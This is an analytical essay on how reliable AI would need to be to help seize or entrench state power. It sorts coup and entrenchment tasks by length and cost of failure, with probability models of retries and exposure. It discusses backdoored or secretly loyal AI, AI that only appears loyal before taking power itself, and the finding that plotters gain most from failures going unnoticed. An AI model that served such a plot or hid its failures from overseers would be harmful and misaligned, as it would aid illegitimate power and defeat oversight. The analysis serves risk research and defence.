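# How long the tasks of seizing power last, how much error they tolerate, and which of them AI can already do

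## What does it mean to ask how reliable AI must be for a seizure of power?

In a seizure of power, one person or a small group takes control of a state and breaks or removes the legal limits on their power. People who attempt this have always depended on others, such as soldiers to hold buildings, officials to carry out decrees, and engineers to keep broadcasts running. AI policy researchers now ask whether AI could do enough of this work to make those people unnecessary, and how reliable it would have to be.

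The answer matters mostly because it affects when the danger begins. If only very dependable AI could help a would-be ruler, the danger won't arrive until someone works out how to make AI that dependable, which nobody has yet done, and safeguards can perhaps wait. If AI that makes mistakes and sometimes strays from its orders is good enough for part of the work, some of the danger comes earlier.

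### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

A coup is an illegal and abrupt seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually with armed force or the threat of it. In 1967, for instance, sixty soldiers removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, gives this example and a count of over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

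In a self-coup, or executive coup, a leader already in office seizes powers beyond those allowed by law. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

Entrenchment is slower. Over months or years, a ruler removes the courts, elections, press and rivals that limit him, often by steps that each look lawful. In Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004, the government refused to renew the licence of a leading opposition television channel in 2007, and a referendum abolished term limits in 2009. Entrenchment can also end in a self-coup, once too few checks remain for anyone to stop it.

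Sixty soldiers is not many, and Davidson and colleagues mention a coup in Ghana in 1981 that took only ten. Ten men can take over a government only if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. It may stay there for reasons including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, confusion about what is going on, inertia, or a belief that the coup already has wide support. By the next morning, the new ruler needs the active cooperation of many more people, because tax offices have to collect taxes, police have to turn up for work, and ministries have to act on what he signs.

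All of these people can refuse. Soldiers often refuse orders to help with a coup. Officials resign, as the US attorney general and his deputy did in October 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. Employees go to the press. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extends the point to large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and whoever runs a project of that size has to convince the workers that its purpose is good, or at least acceptable, but might not have to if the workers were AIs.

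### The precondition argument

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend them to do. Many discussions of AI and political power assume that this work has to succeed before anyone can use AI to take over a country. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. To replace the people who might refuse, a would-be ruler needs AI that obeys.
2. AI that obeys requires a solution to the alignment problem.
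3. So power grabs by humans with AI become a risk only after alignment has succeeded.

Few writers argue outright that power grabs must wait until alignment is solved. More often, the order in which they discuss the dangers implies it. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes that researchers have dealt with malfunctions, common misuse and alignment itself before it turns to the problem of who holds power. *The alignment trap* describes natural checks on power that could vanish once AI supplies perfect loyalty. Writers can assume solved alignment for the sake of discussion without claiming that power grabs must wait for it, but readers can easily infer that the dangers will arise in the order they are discussed.

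The argument seems strong for one kind of coup, in which AI does nearly everything. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that announced the Forethought report, a commenter points out that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power on his behalf. He can't easily have humans watch over it, because most humans oppose what he is doing, so an AI with aims of its own would have a very easy opportunity to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power back to the coup leader instead, that would suggest alignment had been going pretty well. The argument applies much less to a ruler who keeps his generals and his ten thousand loyal officials and uses AI to read the mail.

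How reliably an AI must obey depends on the task. The claim that obedient AI requires solved alignment overlooks this, because it treats obedience as one property that a system either has or lacks. If a program writes comments praising the government and one in ten is off topic, or the program declines to write it, the operator discards it or never notices. An armed robot at the door of a parliament has much less room for error. It has to tell deputies from cleaners, hold its fire until someone with authority says otherwise, and keep to its orders through hours of confusion while people dispute whether those orders are legal. One wrong shot might turn the army against the plotters, and one refusal might let the deputies in to vote.

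The word "solved" is no more precise than "obeys". *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the standard "quite hazy". Its author once pictured the goal as AI to which people would happily hand almost any amount of power, but now thinks this is the wrong standard to focus on. Under that earlier standard, the claim is false for the program that writes comments, since nobody needs to trust software with that much power before having it write comments. A looser standard might count AI as aligned if it usually does the job its user gives it. The claim would then be true but no longer reassuring, because AI could meet that standard for some jobs long before anyone announced that alignment was solved.

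Dangerous obedience can even come from badly done alignment work. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country under threat that rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when they conflict. As a result, in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order that makes a coup possible, whereas robots built by more careful developers would have refused it.

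### What the Forethought report claims

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reject the precondition, but they are considering AI far more capable than today's. The AI they describe surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They expect such systems to be numerous and fast as well as skilled. They estimate that a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI uses computation as efficiently as the human brain does.

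From there they derive three ways AI could raise the risk of a coup. Leaders of institutions could replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build AI with a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. And a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. All of this, they write, depends on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, which they judged too limited to help significantly with coups. That judgment is now eighteen months old, a long time in this field, and it concerned AI as a whole. It leaves open whether AI could already do some of the component tasks, the separate kinds of work that a coup or an entrenchment needs.

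They argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not alignment work succeeds. If people learn to align AI with a chosen goal, someone can align it with the goals of one person or a small group over the good of society, and use it to stage a coup. If people fail without realising it, a plotter may go ahead with AI that only appears loyal. Such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves. They concede that people are less likely to use AI for a coup when it is obviously misaligned.

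The reasoning about hidden failure is enough to show that a seizure of power doesn't logically require obedient AI, because a plotter acts on his belief that the AI will obey, and he can be wrong about that and still bring down a government. The concession that he must at least hold this belief is more doubtful. It makes sense for AI that commands an army, but less for AI that writes leaflets. A user may know that the system doesn't follow some of its instructions and use it anyway, because the bad leaflets do him no harm.

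Another kind of AI fits none of these cases well. It has no hidden aims and no deep loyalty to anyone. It reliably carries out short, well-specified orders, but on long, loosely specified ones it may lose track of the task or do things nobody asked for. This report calls it short-horizon obedient AI. The Forethought report is about much stronger systems, but parts of it suggest what a ruler could do with this kind. It observes that governments often hold legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents and widen surveillance. The harm there comes from the quantity of labour and wouldn't require anyone to trust the AI with weapons.

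### Skill and obedience, length and the cost of failure

AI can fail its user through lack of skill or lack of obedience, and the two are easy to confuse. Obedience here means accepting an order and staying within it until the task is done. If you hire a decorator to paint the hall white by Friday, an unskilled one leaves streaks and drips. A disobedient one may paint beautifully but refuse the job, paint the hall green because he prefers green, or finish the hall and start on the kitchen. You can give the unskilled decorator a simpler wall and check it afterwards. The disobedient one needs watching while he works, and becoming a better painter doesn't make him easier to manage.

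If a painter paints your hall green when you asked for another colour, you can't always tell from the wall whether he ignored you or picked up the wrong tin. Tests of AI that record only whether a task succeeded have the same problem, because they don't separate disobedience from mistakes. Refusal also counts as disobedience to the person giving the order, so a plotter would consider a system that declines to help with a coup unreliable, even if everyone else would be grateful for the refusal.

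Obedience also comes in degrees, and jobs that give an AI system more freedom tend to require more of it. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways of tampering with an AI system. A backdoor changes what the system does on a few rare inputs. A secret loyalty makes the system work for its hidden master reliably and flexibly, even in situations he never foresaw. They thought backdoors might well be feasible in 2025, but that it would be very hard to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

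This is one reason to sort the component tasks by length. Task length means the working time a skilled person needs for one unit of the task, not how long the campaign lasts. An entrenchment may take five years and still consist largely of jobs that take an hour. Researchers also use task length to describe AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

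How reliable the AI has to be depends on the consequences of failure as well as the length of the task, because one mistake in a short task may end the whole attempt. So the tasks also need sorting by whether the attempt could absorb a failure, recover from it with some loss, or not survive it. The damage often depends less on which task failed than on who finds out, since even a trivial mistake can be fatal if it exposes the attempt to people who can stop it. The Forethought report points out that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would need many workers over a long period, and that others would notice and shut the project down well before it could challenge national forces.

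How reliable AI must be for a seizure of power has no single answer, because it depends on the task. Suppose that AI gets each post or step right 90% of the time, and that its failures are independent of each other. If it writes 1,000 propaganda posts, about 900 will be usable, which is plenty. But if an operation has 20 steps and every one must succeed, its chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Raising the success rate to 99% adds about 90 usable posts, which makes little difference to the propaganda, but it raises the operation's chance of success to about 82%. Independence is a generous assumption, since many copies of one AI system can all make the same error at once.

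Nobody seems to have published a rating of these tasks by length and by how serious a failure would be, though the search for one was limited. The closest work found was *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study that tests ChatGPT on seven categories of surveillance work. Each category corresponds to a building block of systems that states already run, such as facial recognition or the mapping of people's social ties. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) uses broad domains, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and the control of information. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged broader risks, one of which combines disinformation, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. The task ratings in the following sections are therefore original judgements based on the evidence given with each, and someone who reads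 that evidence differently may reasonably reach a different rating.

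## What tasks make up a seizure of power, and how long does each one last?

Which tasks matter most in a seizure of power depends on what decides whether it succeeds. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that on the night of a coup, most soldiers try to work out who will win so that they can be on that side. If the stronger army always won instead, the important tasks would be moving troops and winning fights, whereas persuasion would matter more if soldiers backed whichever side they agreed with.

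### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. His main example is Ghana (Anderson, 2016).

Singh compares three models of a coup. In the first, a coup is like a battle, and the stronger force wins. In the second, it is like an election in which soldiers back the side they prefer, so grievances over pay or casualties can decide the result. His own model is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what everyone else does. Few drivers, for example, care whether their country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

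Soldiers face a similar problem, with worse consequences for a wrong guess. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup has a chance of succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. For example, a colonel outside the capital who hears gunfire and then a radio broadcast doesn't know what the other battalions will do, and their commanders don't know what he will do.

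A made-up example shows how an officer's expectations about who will win can outweigh his sympathies. Suppose he counts ending up on the losing side as a loss of 10 and siding with the people he prefers as a gain of 2, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. If he prefers the government, joining the coup is worth −10(1 − p) to him and staying loyal is worth 2 − 10p, so joining is better once p is above 0.6. For an officer who prefers the plotters, joining is better once p is above 0.4. If both put the coup's chances at 70%, both join, even though one of them would rather it failed. Only very strong sympathies would outweigh expectations at any odds. If the first officer valued siding with the government at 10 or more, joining would not be the better choice at any value of p.

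Plotters therefore need to raise many officers' estimates of that probability at once, and each officer's estimate depends on what he thinks the others believe. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explains the theory in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Before a coup, soldiers may hate the regime but defend it because they expect their colleagues to. Afterwards, they may dislike the new rulers but obey them for the same reason. To bring about this change, plotters typically take a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy well-known buildings so that the claim looks true. If nobody contradicts them, the silence counts as further evidence. Generals can sometimes do this more quietly by calling the top commanders together, declaring that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and waiting to see whether anyone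 objects.

According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact" and finds that the rank of the plotters is highly correlated with the success of the coup. That correlation fits both this model and the battle model, because a general's claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a sergeant's, and a general also commands more troops. Cases where the models disagree are better evidence. For example, the ten soldiers who took power in Ghana in 1981 could hardly have beaten the rest of the army in a fight.

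Recent attempts give the theory mixed support. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit called CAPSAT sided with protesters and announced that it now commanded all the armed forces. Two days later it held power, having met little armed resistance. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the residences of President Patrice Talon and senior officers, then announced on state television that they had removed him. Loyal troops regained control the same day with Nigerian air support and French intelligence, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). Talon had asked for the help, and Nigeria's president ordered his air force to take over Benin's airspace and help dislodge the plotters from the television station, according to Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025).

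An announcement is of limited use against people who don't need to guess who will win. The Nigerian pilots who intervened in Benin would go home to the same commanders whoever won, so foreign intervention of this kind makes a coup more like a battle again.

The mutiny in Niger on 29 August 2026 is harder to classify. Soldiers seized the air base at the capital's airport, and others attacked the presidential palace. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard and held out for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps, which had perhaps 200 to 300 troops in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. Many of the mutineers came from the front line against jihadists, where losses had been heavy, so grievances explain who mutinied but not why the mutiny failed.

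The mutineers also did very little to persuade the rest of the army. They never made a public statement, according to New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026). Xibaaru's *Niger : La mutinerie à Niamey prend fin après une journée de combats* (2026) relays a different account from the broadcaster RFI, in which they released an anonymous audio recording declaring the country's institutions dissolved. That first message came at midday, about eleven hours after the first shots. Perhaps they weren't trying to take power. The public evidence doesn't yet establish an organised plan to do so, as Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) points out.

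Force and grievances clearly matter, but Singh's theory explains much of what plotters do in the first few hours. It also adds tasks that a purely military account would omit, such as writing a believable announcement and stopping anyone from contradicting it.

### How often coups happen and succeed

About half of all known coup attempts succeed, though the figure depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne still update the dataset they introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Up to 2024 the dataset held 491 attempts, roughly one per country every 25 years. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successes for the same period, or 49.9%. Powell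 and Thyne tentatively added Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions for the following weeks, so these totals will change.

A second dataset, Colpus, covers the period since the Second World War. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced it to record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. To be included, an event must involve a concrete, observable and illegal act by soldiers or civilians who are trying to seize executive power. John Chin and Joe Wright reported in Asia Times in December 2024 that half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, which agrees with Powell and Thyne, compared with more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders. They had recorded 46 of these self-coup attempts since 1945, about a third of them in the most recent decade.

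Powell and Thyne's list excludes self-coups, the kind of seizure most likely to succeed, because nobody in a self-coup is trying to unseat the executive. Leaving them out also affects which tasks look important. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most ordinary coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders. In over half of self-coups in democracies, the executive targets the courts or the legislature, and in around 40% he tries to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involve an emergency declaration. A president attempting a self-coup therefore needs compliant lawyers and officials at least as much as he needs military force.

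Other counts define coups differently. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) defines a coup as a forceful seizure that substantially changes both the leadership and the policies of the previous regime, and it leaves out the smallest countries. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list of 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded 54% of the time if you leave out the conspiracies, or 41% if you count them as failures. The true rate for plots must be lower still, because many plotters surely gave up before anyone noticed.

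These lists mostly omit entrenchment, so its progress has to be measured another way. Chin and Wright don't count it as a coup when the legislature and courts approve an extension of a president's term limits, as happened in Bolivia under Evo Morales in 2017, because the procedure was constitutional.

### Three clocks

Preparing a seizure of power takes weeks to months, the open attempt takes hours to days, and entrenchment takes years.

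Preparation is the hardest task to time because successful plotters have little reason to reveal when they began. The range given here is rough and comes from a few failed attempts that were closely investigated. In the Soviet Union, the head of the KGB, the security service, had his staff working on emergency measures by December 1990, eight months before the coup attempt. Turkish prosecutors said the final planning meetings for the 2016 coup attempt took place about a week before it began, though the network behind it was older. South Korean prosecutors alleged that President Yoon Suk Yeol began discussing emergency powers with senior security officials around March 2024, nine months before he declared martial law.

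One informer can stop the plot at any point during this time. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) recounts that Malian authorities arrested two generals and more than fifty military personnel after a reported coup attempt in August 2025, and that Burkina Faso's rulers said they had uncovered a plot in January 2026. Rulers have reasons to invent or exaggerate plots, so some such discoveries may really be purges.

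The open attempt starts when the plotters show themselves. In the failures described here, it lasted from a few hours in South Korea to about three days in the Soviet Union, with Benin and Niger in between at a day or less. Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule gives a reasonable outer limit for the successful attempts. After a week in control, the new ruler's problems are mostly those of running a country. A new ruler can still lose power after that. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because of widespread discontent.

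Researchers have systematic data on entrenchment. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts to score many aspects of democracy each year, so researchers can date the start and end of a decline. Walz's *Disruption or Erosion* (2023) uses these data to identify 94 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became less democratic. Sixty-nine of them lasted five years or less, and 25 lasted longer. Fifteen were still under way when Walz wrote. Of the 79 that had finished, 73 ended in a change of regime.

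Walz tried cut-offs from one year to ten, and five years best separated the fast declines from the slow ones, though both groups still varied a lot. He attributes this to the length of an electoral term, which is about five years. A leader who wants to avoid being voted out can change the rules before the next election, or move slowly enough that voters and the opposition don't see a clear moment to resist. The 69 short episodes show that "years" can mean two or three, but they include military coups, so they don't show that most entrenchment is quick.

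The pace also varies with the ruler and the institution. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) judge in *Democracy Report 2026* that American democracy declined in 2025 at a speed unprecedented in modern history. Their measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third that year, while their measures of elections stayed stable. These are expert judgements, and the episode isn't over.

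A seizure of power that takes several years gives opponents more than one chance to respond. Poland's democracy began to decline in 2015, and voters replaced the governing party in 2023. In 2024, Botswana's voters ended nearly six decades of rule by the same party. Nord and colleagues found that the decline in both countries reversed before democracy broke down.

Coup leaders can begin entrenching themselves once they have removed a government. The soldiers who took over Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 have since spent much of their effort on laws and personnel. Mali banned political parties in 2025 and gave its leadership a renewable five-year term without elections. Burkina Faso dissolved its parties in January 2026. People had to draft each of these measures, and officials across each country had to apply them.

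### Three failures and the tasks that went wrong

#### The Soviet Union, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who together controlled almost every armed force in the country. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow.

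They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. A KGB unit surrounded his country house before dawn but never received the order to seize him, and he drove into Moscow to the Russian parliament building. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside it and called the takeover illegal. State television, which the plotters supposedly controlled, showed part of the scene that evening. At the plotters' press conference, viewers could see that the acting president, Gennady Yanayev, had shaking hands.

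The plotters' high rank would normally have given them good odds, but their chance to detain Yeltsin at home passed within hours of the first announcement. The coup took two more days to collapse. An assault on the parliament building might still have rescued it, but by then every officer knew there was another president to obey and where to find him. On the night of 20 August, commanders who were supposed to prepare the assault stalled or refused, and the next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

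#### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey's coup plotters lost their secrecy before they acted, when an army officer warned the intelligence service on the afternoon of 15 July 2016. The plotters had meant to begin at three the next morning, when most people would be asleep, but they started that evening instead, while the streets were full.

The plotters blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul and took the chief of the general staff hostage. Just after midnight, they made a presenter on the state broadcaster read out a statement that the armed forces had taken control. They hadn't caught President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was at a seaside resort. Within half an hour of the statement, he spoke by video call on a private news channel and asked people to go out into the streets. Commandos reached his hotel after he had left. The general commanding the army in Istanbul told the public that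 only a small group was involved. Soldiers on the main bridge surrendered the next morning.

The plotters needed to capture the president and silence him, and they failed to do either. They took the state broadcaster, as coup plotters traditionally do, but left private channels and mobile phones working. So within half an hour, soldiers all over Turkey learned that the government still existed.

#### South Korea, December 2024

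President Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:29 pm on 3 December 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. But under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so Yoon's troops had to keep attendance in the chamber below 151.

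The soldiers didn't stop the National Assembly from voting in time. An officer at the command responsible for the capital's airspace later testified that he had repeatedly withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters, which delayed them by around forty minutes. Members climbed fences to get in while staff obstructed the soldiers inside and crowds gathered outside. Links' *South Korea* reports that 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law at 1:02 am, 153 minutes after the declaration. At about 4:30 am, Yoon said he would withdraw the order.

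The task that failed was sealing one building, and that failure decided the outcome in just over two and a half hours. Yoon also seems to have gone ahead without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual, and 18 members of that party voted against him. Chin and Wright write that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. Even so, *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the emerging details show the country's democracy barely survived.

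#### Short tasks that depend on long ones

We can't know whether any of these attempts would have succeeded if the plotters had completed the task they failed at. The Soviet coup might have failed for some other reason even with Yeltsin in custody. Still, in each country the plotters failed at a task that takes minutes or hours, such as arresting someone or closing a building. In Moscow and Seoul, that short task depended on a much longer one. Soldiers will storm a parliament if their commanders are willing to order it, but commanders need weeks of conversations with people they trust to become willing, and they may never do so.

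### The tasks and their lengths

Judging by Singh's theory and the three failures, an open attempt involves announcing that the outcome is settled, stopping others from contradicting this, detaining rivals, and moving troops to buildings and holding them. The long preparations for those attempts also involved planning and recruiting commanders. The tasks of entrenchment come mostly from V-Dem's record of what governments do as their countries become less democratic. Nord and colleagues found that of the 44 countries in decline in 2025, 32 censored the media and 30 repressed civil society. Both require someone to watch what people say and whom they meet. In Venezuela and the Sahel, entrenchment also involved drafting laws and replacing judges and officers.

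Cyber operations barely feature in this history, but they belong on the list because plotters once sent soldiers to occupy the telephone exchange, and its modern equivalent is a set of computer networks.

The working times in the table are estimates based on the nature of the work, because no source used here timed it. It wouldn't be surprising if they were two or three times too high or too low. When a task needs a team, the time is per member.

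A censorship campaign can last for years even though each task in it takes only minutes. Suppose a censor needs two minutes to decide whether to remove a post. In an eight-hour day he makes 240 decisions, and in five years of 250 working days each he makes 300,000. When someone recruits a general, each conversation may last only an hour, but the tenth depends on what the two men said in the first nine, so the effective length of the task is closer to that of the whole relationship. The table gives both lengths where they differ this much.

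| Task | One unit | Working time for one unit | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and bargaining with commanders and party leaders | One conversation, or one person won over | About an hour for a conversation; weeks to months for a person | Preparation, open attempt |
| Planning and coordination | One complete plan, or one change to it | Days to weeks for a plan; minutes to hours for a change | Preparation, open attempt |
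| Propaganda and public announcements | One post, or one official statement | Minutes for a post; an hour or more for a statement | Open attempt, entrenchment |
| Censorship | One decision to remove or allow something | Seconds to minutes | Open attempt, entrenchment |
| Surveillance | One message checked, or one file on a person | Seconds to minutes for a message; hours to days for a file | Preparation, entrenchment |
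| Logistics | One movement or supply order | Minutes to hours | All three |
| Cyber operations | One intrusion or disruption of a network | Hours to weeks | All three |
| Detaining rivals | One arrest | Minutes to hours | Open attempt, entrenchment |
| Holding buildings and policing streets | One shift at one post | About 8 to 12 hours | Open attempt, entrenchment |
| Legal drafting | One decree or law | Hours to weeks | Preparation, entrenchment |
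| Routine administration | One permit, payment or dismissal letter | Minutes to an hour | Entrenchment |
| Purging and filling offices | One official or judge vetted | Hours to days | Entrenchment |

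## How can the cost of a single failure be measured?

Whether a plotter could hand a task to unreliable AI depends on how much harm a failure would do to the plot, as well as on how long the task takes. An arrest and a supply order both take minutes to hours, but Yeltsin's escape helped to defeat a coup, whereas a lorry that drives to the wrong barracks usually delays the delivery by an afternoon. The harm depends on whether anyone can try again and who has noticed the failure in the meantime. Simple probability is enough to compare such cases.

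In the formulas that follow, p is the probability that one try succeeds, so 0.9 means nine times in ten. Refusals and blunders both count as failures. If AI accepts 95% of orders and properly carries out 95% of those it accepts, then p is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

### When every step has to work

Suppose a job has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then p^n. For a job with 100 steps, that is 37% if each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, and 90% if each has a 99.9% chance. This difference in skill would be hard to detect by watching a single step, but it determines whether the job usually fails or usually succeeds.

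*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this kind of multiplication to production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, output rises steeply with skill, and workers who make few mistakes end up working with each other.

Well-prepared plotters lose more by giving one step of a plot to unreliable AI than desperate plotters do. Suppose a person would get that step right 99% of the time and AI would get it right 90% of the time. If everything else in the plot has an 80% chance of going well, using AI for the step lowers the overall chance of success from about 79% to 72%. If everything else has only a 20% chance, the overall chance drops from about 20% to 18%.

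The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that the theory also assumes several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. That holds for some tasks in a takeover, such as guarding the gate of a parliament, where five officers who might each open it can't replace one steady officer. Speechwriting is different, because if AI writes nine dull speeches and one good one, someone can discard the nine and use the good one.

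### When the plotters can try again

If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. If p is 0.3, ten tries all fail about 3% of the time, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

Retries can also make a chain of steps more likely to succeed. If someone notices each failed step and can repeat it once, a step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%. The 20-step operation's chance of success then rises from 12% to 82%, without any improvement in the AI.

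People who test AI agents use both calculations. They write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) defines both and warns that repeated runs may not be independent, because they may share conditions such as the wording of the prompt or the difficulty of the task.

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long people need for the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when METR ran the same AI system on the same task several times, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with chances of success that depended only on the system and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%.

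An AI system with a 30% chance of success on every task would solve about 97% of them if it had ten tries at each. A system that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven also succeeds 30% of the time, but it would still be at 30% after ten tries. Real systems fall somewhere in between, so the formula for retries overestimates how many tasks they would solve.

### When a failure gives the game away

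Retries also help less if a failed try can alert someone. Let e be the chance that a failed try exposes the attempt to people who can stop it. Each try then has one of three results. It succeeds, with probability p. It fails and exposes the attempt, with probability (1 − p)e. Or it fails unnoticed, and the plotters try again in the same position as before. If they can keep going for as long as they like, the unnoticed failures drop out of the calculation, and the chance of success before exposure is

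p / (p + (1 − p)e).

This is ordinary probability and doesn't come from a study of real coups. Here are some values:

| Chance that one try succeeds (p) | e = 0.01 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 90% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 97% | 88% |

An agent that succeeds once in ten tries, and whose failures are almost never noticed, is more likely to succeed before it is caught than an agent that succeeds six times in ten but gives itself away in a fifth of its failures. Exposure can therefore matter more than skill. Dividing e, the chance that a failure exposes the agent, by 20 multiplies the odds of succeeding before exposure by 20, whatever the value of p, the chance that a try succeeds. Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies those odds by only 3.5. For the same reason, people trying to prevent a takeover may gain more from noticing failures than from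 making each attempt more difficult.

The formula assumes unlimited time, which is closer to true of entrenchment than of a coup. Yoon's troops, for example, had about two and a half hours to stop the vote in the National Assembly. If there is time for only three tries, with a p of 0.3 and an e of 0.01, the chance of success is 65%, and nearly all of the remaining 35% is the chance of running out of tries. The formula also simplifies by treating exposure as the end of the attempt, but Turkey's plotters went ahead on the evening of 15 July after an officer had given them away.

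### When the average is what counts

Some tasks don't require any particular attempt to succeed. For example, if p is 0.9 and the 1,000 propaganda posts fail independently, usually between about 880 and 920 of them will be usable. The operator can plan around that without knowing which posts will be bad.

Small risks of exposure add up when the volume is large. If each bad post has one chance in a thousand of revealing something the operator wants to hide, 100 bad posts carry a risk of about 10%, and 10,000 make exposure almost certain. This matters more for a covert campaign than for a government that praises itself openly, which has much less to hide.

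The bigger threat to volume tasks is correlated failure, which happens when errors are not independent. Ten thousand copies of one AI system may all misread the same instruction, whereas the same number of officials would make somewhat different mistakes.

Correlated errors reduce the effective number of workers. If N copies make errors with correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent workers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to hardly more. The group answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and a single copy 70.2%,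 a difference within the margin of error.

Part of the overlap seems to come from the common practice of training models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of small models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this training. Mixing two kinds of model helped, but the mix was equivalent to only about 2.3 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues used questions built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations, and the largest model they tested is small by today's standards.

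Larger comparisons between different models also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

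How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what you compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models tend to fail together simply because some questions are hard. An operator whose copies have all failed may not care why until he looks for a replacement. If the question was hard for everyone, another company's model or a person may do no better.

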